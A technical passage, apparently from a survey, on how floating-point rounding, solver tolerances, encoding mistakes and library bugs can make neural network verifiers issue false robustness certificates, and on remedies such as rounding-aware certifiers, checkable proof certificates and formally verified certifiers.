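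Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, used this method to check 115 properties of mathematical and activation functions, including linear bounds on the sigmoid. Only 86 held for every 32-bit input. Rounding breaks many properties that are true of the exact functions.

SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases over the reals, but a 32-bit program that computes it can return a smaller result for a larger input. At x = 15, the program returns exactly 15/16 = 0.9375. At x = 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, which is halfway between the two nearest 32-bit numbers, 16.00000191 and 16.00000381. The program rounds it up, which makes the denominator slightly too large, and returns 0.93749994. An enclosure that relies on SoftSign always increasing is correct for the exact function but can miss values that this program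 returns.

Two 32-bit inputs have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, far too many to test. Software verifiers can reason about floating-point code without running it on every input, but they work poorly on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew in advance that 450 of the programs were safe and 462 were not. On average, the verifiers were right on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

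The C standard doesn't specify the exact results of functions such as the exponential, so the team also supplied code for them, but this brought no visible improvement.

### How errors grow through the layers

The rounding budget for the sigmoid line applies when the program and the proof use the same x. In a deployed network, x comes from earlier layers and already contains rounding errors. Suppose a neuron adds 128 products whose absolute values sum to 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change the total by up to about 128 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 10 ≈ 7.6 × 10⁻⁵. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25, so its output can change by up to about 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 16 times the slack of the example line. The actual error is usually much smaller than this worst case because individual errors partly cancel.

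Later layers can magnify the error. Murray bounds it with a rule that moves forward one layer at a time:

D_ℓ = α_ℓ D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ.

D_ℓ is an upper bound on the distance between the floating-point outputs of layer ℓ and the exact ones. The factor α_ℓ is slightly larger than the most the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and β_ℓ is the rounding error the layer adds. The inputs are exact, so D₀ = 0. If each layer adds an error of 10⁻⁶ and can triple the error from earlier layers, the bound after eight layers is about 0.0033, or 3,280 times the error a single layer adds.

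A fixed slack for each line can't cover this growth, because the error depends on the weights, the number of products and the size of the values, while LinSyn's slack is the same for every neuron.

### False certificates from rounding

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes a search for inputs that expose floating-point errors. The search found false certificates from two verifiers. According to Murray, it looked for inputs whose distance from a change of label was almost exactly the certified radius. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues showed that an attacker can also build a network to exploit rounding. They point out that a complete verifier's guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but both the network and the verifier use floating point.

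These attacks targeted complete verifiers, which leave no room for rounding error. Murray tested whether Lipschitz certification, a more cautious method, would tolerate it. This method uses a number L that limits how fast the margin can change with the input. If the margin at an input is greater than Lε, the label can't change within distance ε of that input. L is usually larger than necessary, so the test rejects many robust inputs. The certifier Murray attacked computes with exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, but the proof assumes that the network also uses exact arithmetic.

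The first search could choose any 32-bit input. It found false certificates for all three image networks, and Murray stopped after collecting 30 for each. The certificates' radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. When the networks ran in float16, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

The second search used ordinary test images at the radii normally used for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. It found no false certificates.

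Murray then changed the networks to increase the rounding error. In the digit network, he added 1,000,000 to the value of every neuron in the last hidden layer before its ReLU, and set constants in the output layer to cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and L stays the same. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large values cause large rounding errors, which the constants don't remove. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the program labels differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

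The search may have missed others, so these numbers are minimums. They show that rounding can matter at ordinary radii when someone designs the weights to exploit it. Rounding caused no known problem on test images for the three normally trained networks, but the certifier cannot distinguish such networks from ones designed to exploit rounding.

### Solver tolerances that can hide a counterexample

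Rounding in the verifier is a separate source of error. Many complete verifiers use linear or mixed-integer programming solvers, which also have tolerances but don't give dReal's guarantee.

By default, the commercial solver Gurobi accepts solutions that violate each constraint by up to 10⁻⁶. When the constraints describe a property the user wants, an accepted solution can therefore slightly violate that property. For example, LinSyn fits a candidate upper-bound line by linear programming, so the line might lie slightly below the curve even at a sampled point. This is harmless because dReal checks the line afterwards.

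When the constraints describe a counterexample, loosening them should cause only false alarms, as in dReal, but the resulting error in a neuron's output can be large. A common encoding of ReLU gives each neuron a variable z that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and requires the output to be at most uz, where u is the neuron's largest possible input. If u is 1,000 and the solver accepts z = 0.00001 as zero, a neuron that should output 0 can output 0.01.

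A wrong answer of "no solution" is the more serious problem. dReal gives this answer only after it has ruled out every box using outward rounding. In an ordinary solver, rounding errors can go in either direction. If the smallest margin in one branch of the search is −10⁻⁹ but the solver computes it as +10⁻⁹, it discards a branch that contains a real counterexample, and the verifier may then certify a false property.

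The comparison between Gurobi and IBEX mentioned earlier is only weak evidence of this danger. Tsao and Talbot solved equations with sines and cosines rather than checking a neural network, and the differences they found were far below Gurobi's tolerance, so they show only that Gurobi's solution was approximate.

### The JET experiment

Tsao and Talbot also tested network verifiers directly. They built JET, a solver that runs branch and prune with outward rounding on a graphics processor. It splits only the network's inputs, since the inputs determine all the other values.

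Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine of the 100 problems in SAT-ReLU, a set used in the 2025 verification competition. Each network has a single hidden layer. Each tool had five minutes per problem. Tsao and Talbot turned off the attacks that some tools use to find counterexamples before the main search. They left out IBEX because it crashed on these problems.

The table shows the three smallest problems. On the first and third problems, an answer of "unsat" is a false certificate. Where two answers are given, the first is from a CPU and the second from a GPU.

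| Problem | Correct answer | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | Marabou | JET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1 | sat | unsat / unsat | timeout / unsat | sat | sat | sat |
| Small 2 | unsat | unknown / unknown | unsat / unsat | unsat | timeout | timeout |
| Small 3 | sat | unsat / unknown | timeout / unsat | sat | sat | sat |

All five false certificates were on the same two problems. PyRAT uses outward rounding on a CPU, where it made no errors but solved only one of the nine problems. On a GPU it relies on PyTorch, which has no option for setting the rounding direction.

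On the six larger problems, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and JET all ran out of time. Marabou found four counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved five problems and crashed on the sixth.

This sample is too small to estimate how often verifiers are wrong, and the settings were unusual. In the competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no errors on the 100 problems. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false certificates to rounding but report no run at higher precision that would rule out other faults.

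The SAT-ReLU problems may also be unusually sensitive to rounding. Manino and colleagues show how to turn a logic puzzle into a ReLU network, with inputs between 0 and 1 standing for true and false. Part of the network computes x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each input, which is zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample must make the sum of these values exactly zero, so it is an isolated point with no slack. If the SAT-ReLU problems use the same construction, an error of 10⁻⁷ in a bound could exclude the only counterexample.

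JET made no errors, but it solved only two of the nine problems, both by finding a counterexample. It never returned "unsat", so the experiment did not test whether its certificates are correct, which depends on its method and the quality of its code.

### Bounding the execution error separately

A proof over the reals is still useful if a second proof limits how far the floating-point program's output can differ from the exact network's. Suppose that, for every input in the region, the exact margin is proved to be at least M and rounding changes it by at most E. The program's margin is then at least M − E, so the label can't change if M is greater than E.

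Murray's certifier applies this idea to the Lipschitz test. It starts from the margin that the program computes at the original input x, and needs a guarantee for every other input x′ within a distance ε. The argument has three steps:

1. The exact margin at x is at least the computed margin minus E₁, the largest possible rounding error at x.
2. The exact margin at x′ is lower than the one at x by at most Lε.
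3. The computed margin at x′ is at least the exact one minus E₂, the largest possible rounding error anywhere within ε of x.

The certifier accepts the input if the computed margin at x is greater than Lε + E₁ + E₂. It also checks for overflow, because the error limits would not apply if a number overflowed. It rejected every false certificate found in the earlier experiments.

The extra terms reduce the number of inputs the certifier can accept. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the results to get tighter error limits.

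| Network | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST-ByClass (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

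Allowing for rounding lowers the certified share only slightly except on the photographs, where it falls by 27 percentage points without the measurements. The share for EMNIST-ByClass falls by only about one point with the same hidden layers, so network size doesn't explain the difference. The photographs have more input values, which makes the activations larger and increases the rounding limits, while the allowed change is smaller. In 64-bit arithmetic, allowing for rounding doesn't lower the certified share. In float16, the limits are so large that the certifier accepts no inputs.

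ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, instead allows for rounding at each product, and these allowances build up through the network. Murray compared the two approaches by the share of images that were both certified and correctly classified, using a lenient version of ERAN that undercounts 32-bit rounding. On the photographs, the share fell from 41.3% to 3.0% for ERAN and from 36.0% to 27.5% for Murray's certifier with measurements. On the digits, ERAN lost less than half a percentage point. The two tools certify regions of different shapes, so each tool's own loss is more informative than the difference between the tools.

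In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues represent the network's rounding errors by intervals of real numbers and then solve a mixed-integer program. Their tool, FMIPVerify, accounts for rounding errors in the deployed network, but an ordinary mixed-integer solver also makes rounding errors, which would still need to be handled separately. The method has also been hard to scale. Murray notes that the networks it was tested on were about a tenth the size of his and used images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels.

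Murray's theory doesn't yet cover the sigmoid or tanh because it requires activation functions that the program computes without rounding, such as ReLU. He expects each function that rounds to add one more term to the error bound. For the sigmoid on the example region, that term would come from the error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ calculated earlier, which later layers could magnify.

The error bounds also depend on how the hardware rounds. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small 32-bit results with zero instead of rounding them normally, and a slightly larger error term covers this case. His bounds hold for any order of addition within a neuron, and that order is one of the main differences between machines. They don't cover hardware that merges several operations into one or uses its own reduced-precision arithmetic.

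## Errors in the encoding or the solver, and proofs that can be rechecked

If the solver works correctly, an "unsat" answer means that the formula the user entered has no solution. The bound can still be false if the formula describes the wrong function or region.

### Mistakes in the formula

Programs compute GELU in two ways. One multiplies x by the exact cumulative normal distribution, calculated with the error function. The other approximates this with the tanh formula from the LinSyn experiments. PyTorch offers both and uses the exact version by default.

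The two curves differ slightly. Within about 1.9 of zero, the tanh version is lower by at most 0.00023. Farther out, it is higher by at most 0.00047, at x = ±2.7. This maximum difference is about 400 times LinSyn's slack of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

Suppose a user wants an upper line for GELU on [1.5, 4] and encodes the exact version. The best line is the tangent at the midpoint, 2.75. After an upward shift of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, the line has a height of 2.74181 at the midpoint, and dReal correctly accepts it. If the network uses the tanh version, its GELU returns 2.74228 at that point, so the line is too low by 0.00047. Raising the line by another 0.0005 would fix this, but a user who knew about the difference would encode the tanh version instead.

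Shortened constants usually cause smaller errors. The tanh formula contains √(2/π), which is about 0.79788456. Writing 0.7979 instead changes GELU by up to 5 × 10⁻⁶, four times LinSyn's slack. The sample query on the dReal project page cuts π to 3.14159265, which does no harm because the inequality holds with more than 1 to spare. The range in that example is a bigger problem. The code limits x₁ to 3.14, but the explanation below it gives the limit as 64. The "unsat" answer covers only values up to 3.14. (The inequality is also true up to 64, but that needs its own proof.)

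Rounding an interval's ends inwards matters most for lines that touch the curve at an end. On [0, 3.5], the chord is a sound lower line for the sigmoid. If a neuron's true upper limit is 3.504 and the tool rounds it to 3.50 before calling the solver, the chord is 0.0004 above the sigmoid at 3.504.

A reversed inequality can make the solver accept a completely wrong line. If a user checking an upper line searches for a point where the sigmoid is below the line instead of above it, the line y = 0 passes, because the sigmoid is never below zero. If the user swaps the ends of the interval [−1, 3.5], every line passes, because no x is both at least 3.5 and at most −1.

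Two test queries catch both mistakes. The solver must accept y = 2 as an upper line and reject y = 0. Comparing the encoded function with the network's output at a few points catches the wrong version of GELU, which these queries miss.

File formats can also cause errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that VNN-LIB, the competition's language for describing properties, originally had no precise syntax or standard parser. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar, strict types and ready-made parsers.

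### Planted counterexamples

Even with the right formula, a faulty verifier can return a false "unsat", and other verifiers may not expose the error. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set about vision transformers, and no other entrant could refute any of these results. According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

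SoundnessBench plants counterexamples in advance, so it can catch wrong answers without a second check. Zhou and colleagues start with random, randomly labeled inputs, each made up of 10 to 75 numbers. For half of them, they pick a point near a corner of the allowed box around the input and choose a wrong label for that point. The other half have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every claim is false.

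Training then has two conflicting goals. The network must give the wrong label at each planted point and the right label at the inputs where an attack comes closest to changing it. Training stops increasing the wrong class's lead at a planted point once it reaches 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier to find. Training only on the newest attack results tends to undo earlier progress, so each step uses results from the last 300 rounds. Finally, Zhou and colleagues discard every planted point that a much stronger attack can find.

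The table shows how many false claims each verifier reported as proved on the five networks that exposed errors. Where there are two numbers, the first is for splitting neurons' ranges and the second is for splitting the input box.

| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
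| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, but neither supported the vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both use auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When it moved by less, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Two verifiers that agree are therefore weak evidence if they share code. The repair of auto_LiRPA fixed both tools. Marabou's developers suspect its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

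The 2026 competition included 60 SoundnessBench problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of them, and Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", found counterexamples to 39. Vibecheck received no penalties, α,β-CROWN received one, and NeuralSAT received eight. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers and missing counterexamples together, so these penalties don't show whether α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT issued a false certificate.

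The competition also changed how it checks counterexamples. Earlier rules allowed small violations of a problem's constraints, so "sat" and "unsat" could both count as correct for the same problem, much as they can with a delta-complete solver. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the input constraints exactly. If the network's output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise tools that answered "unsat".

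### Faults in SMT solvers

Documented cases of a wrong "unsat" from dReal are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that such errors don't occur, because a user who receives "unsat" gets no counterexample to test and has little reason to look further. A bug in a library dReal uses could also affect its answers.

*Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* describes one such fault from dReal's development. The C library in Ubuntu 12.10 had serious errors in its exponential and trigonometric functions. With the processor set to round upwards, it returned a value above 10⁵³ for sin(−2.437592), which is about −0.65. That error only makes an enclosure uselessly wide, but an error in the other direction could make the solver discard a box that contains a counterexample.

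Widely used solvers have soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced overflow check in the SMT solver cvc5 that could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs. TBTL found and fixed the bug while testing its own verifier. The faulty code handles finite fields, so the bug does not directly affect real-number bounds.

### What a proof certificate contains

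A solver can record why it discarded each box, so that a separate program can check the reasons for errors. The record is a tree with the whole region at the top. Each split produces two smaller boxes, and each box at the bottom is stored with a reason why it contains no counterexample.

A line with a large slack has a short certificate. If we raise the example line by 0.25, to y = 0.20432x + 0.76110, four boxes are enough. We split first at 1, then split the two halves at 0 and 2. The table rounds the line's values down and the sigmoid's values up.

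| Box | Lowest value of the line | Highest value of the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0.5567 | 0.5000 |
| [0, 1] | 0.7611 | 0.7311 |
| [1, 2] | 0.9654 | 0.8808 |
| [2, 3.5] | 1.1697 | 0.9707 |

A checker has to confirm that the boxes cover [−1, 3.5] and that the line's value is larger than the sigmoid's in every row. For this certificate, it can do so using only fractions. The sigmoid increases, so it is highest at the right end of each box. Stopping the series for e^(−1) after the cubed term gives a lower limit of 1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, so the sigmoid at 1 is at most 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, which is below 0.7611. For e^(−2), stopping after the fifth-power term gives 1/15, so the sigmoid at 2 is at most 15/16 = 0.9375, which is below 0.9654. At zero the sigmoid is exactly 0.5, and in the last box the line is above 1, which the sigmoid never reaches.

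The same format can record contraction. The part the solver removes, such as [2.16, 3.5] when the shift is only 0.02, becomes a box with its own reason.

The checker doesn't need a record of how the solver chose its splits or which contraction methods it used. If a fault in the search leaves a gap between boxes or wrongly discards a box, the checker rejects the certificate. The user then has to trust only the checker and the formula. The checker doesn't detect errors in the formula, so a certificate for the wrong version of GELU would still pass.

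### Checking dReal's proofs

dReal's proofs use two kinds of basic statement: that two boxes cover a third, and that a box contains no solution. Two logical rules combine these into a proof for the whole region, whose length is proportional to the number of steps in the search.

The checker tests each basic statement with simple interval arithmetic, and can also use bounds on a function's slope. dReal's pruning methods are more powerful, so the checker sometimes can't confirm a correct step. It then splits the box and runs dReal again to get a more detailed proof of each part. This process may never end, so the project page advises setting a time limit. The page's sample query led to four such subproblems, and the whole check took less than three seconds.

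A harder test used 916 inequalities from the computer-checked proof about packing spheres. With δ = 0.001 and five minutes for each inequality, dReal returned "unsat" for 107, and the checker confirmed 72 of those proofs. The checker ran out of time on some of the others, so the unconfirmed answers may still be correct. In one case, dReal produced an 11-line proof in 0.01 seconds, but the checker had created 8,191 subproblems when it reached its 300-second limit.

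Checking a proof is simpler than the solver's search, but it can take longer. dReal took 1.7 seconds on one inequality, while the checker took 204 seconds on its proof, which was more than two million lines long.

Certificate length would also be a problem for LinSyn. If each of the 5,216 lines for a digit image needed as many boxes as the sigmoid example, an estimated 2,800, the certificates for one image would contain about 15 million boxes. Enclosures that use the slope would reduce this to about 94,000, but the checker would also have to handle derivatives. Precomputed templates suit certificates better because they are proved only once.

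In *Descriptive Control Theory*, Gao (2014) wrote that a proof assistant could easily check dReal's proofs. *Proof Generation from Delta-Decisions* left implementing the checker in a proof assistant to future work. The checker in the experiments was a separate program that nobody had formally verified.

### Formally verified certifiers

Another remedy is to prove that the certifier's own code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. They therefore chose Lipschitz certification, which needs little code. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each part of the code must do and a verifier tries to prove that it does.

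Tobler and colleagues also found faults in an unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues. The program estimates how much a layer can stretch its input by repeatedly applying the layer to a vector and rescaling the result. It adds 10⁻⁹ to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the estimate too low when the weights are very small. They exploited this fault by shrinking one layer's weights and enlarging the next layer's to compensate. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 digit images were both correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Attacks refuted 8,682 of its certificates. A second fault made the program certify, at any radius, any input for which all classes had the same score, although the smallest change could alter the label.

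Even without these bugs, the method would be unsafe, because its estimates approach the true limit from below. The verified program uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. The square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than the most the matrix can stretch a vector. To tighten this estimate, the program repeatedly replaces the matrix with the product of its transpose and itself, computes the estimate for the result, and then takes one extra square root for each multiplication. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, the true value is 1, and the estimates are 1.414, 1.189, 1.091 and so on, always above 1.

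Using exact fractions makes the preparation slow. On a laptop, computing the limits took 17 minutes for the digit network, 20 minutes for a clothing network and 19 hours for a photograph network. Certifying each output then took about 8 milliseconds. The program certified a share of the digit images only 0.02 percentage points lower than the unverified certifier did. Tobler and colleagues suggest that sound interval arithmetic might be faster than fractions, and cite a formally verified version that Brucker, Cameron-Burke and Stell published in 2024.

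The Dafny proof takes some standard facts about vectors and matrices as axioms, and it covers only ReLU networks without bias terms. It also assumes that the network computes in exact arithmetic, an assumption that the attacks described earlier exploited. Dafny relies on the SMT solver Z3, so a fault in Z3 could in principle cause Dafny to accept an incorrect program.

Murray's 2026 certifier accounts for floating-point execution, but its code is not verified. He proved most of the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, taking a few standard facts about matrices as axioms, and wrote the certifier separately in Python. It computes the limits in 64-bit arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, which is orders of magnitude faster than using fractions.

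Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, then audited the definitions, axioms and main theorems himself. Rocq checks every proof step from the definitions and axioms to the theorems, but it can't check whether a definition describes the intended network.
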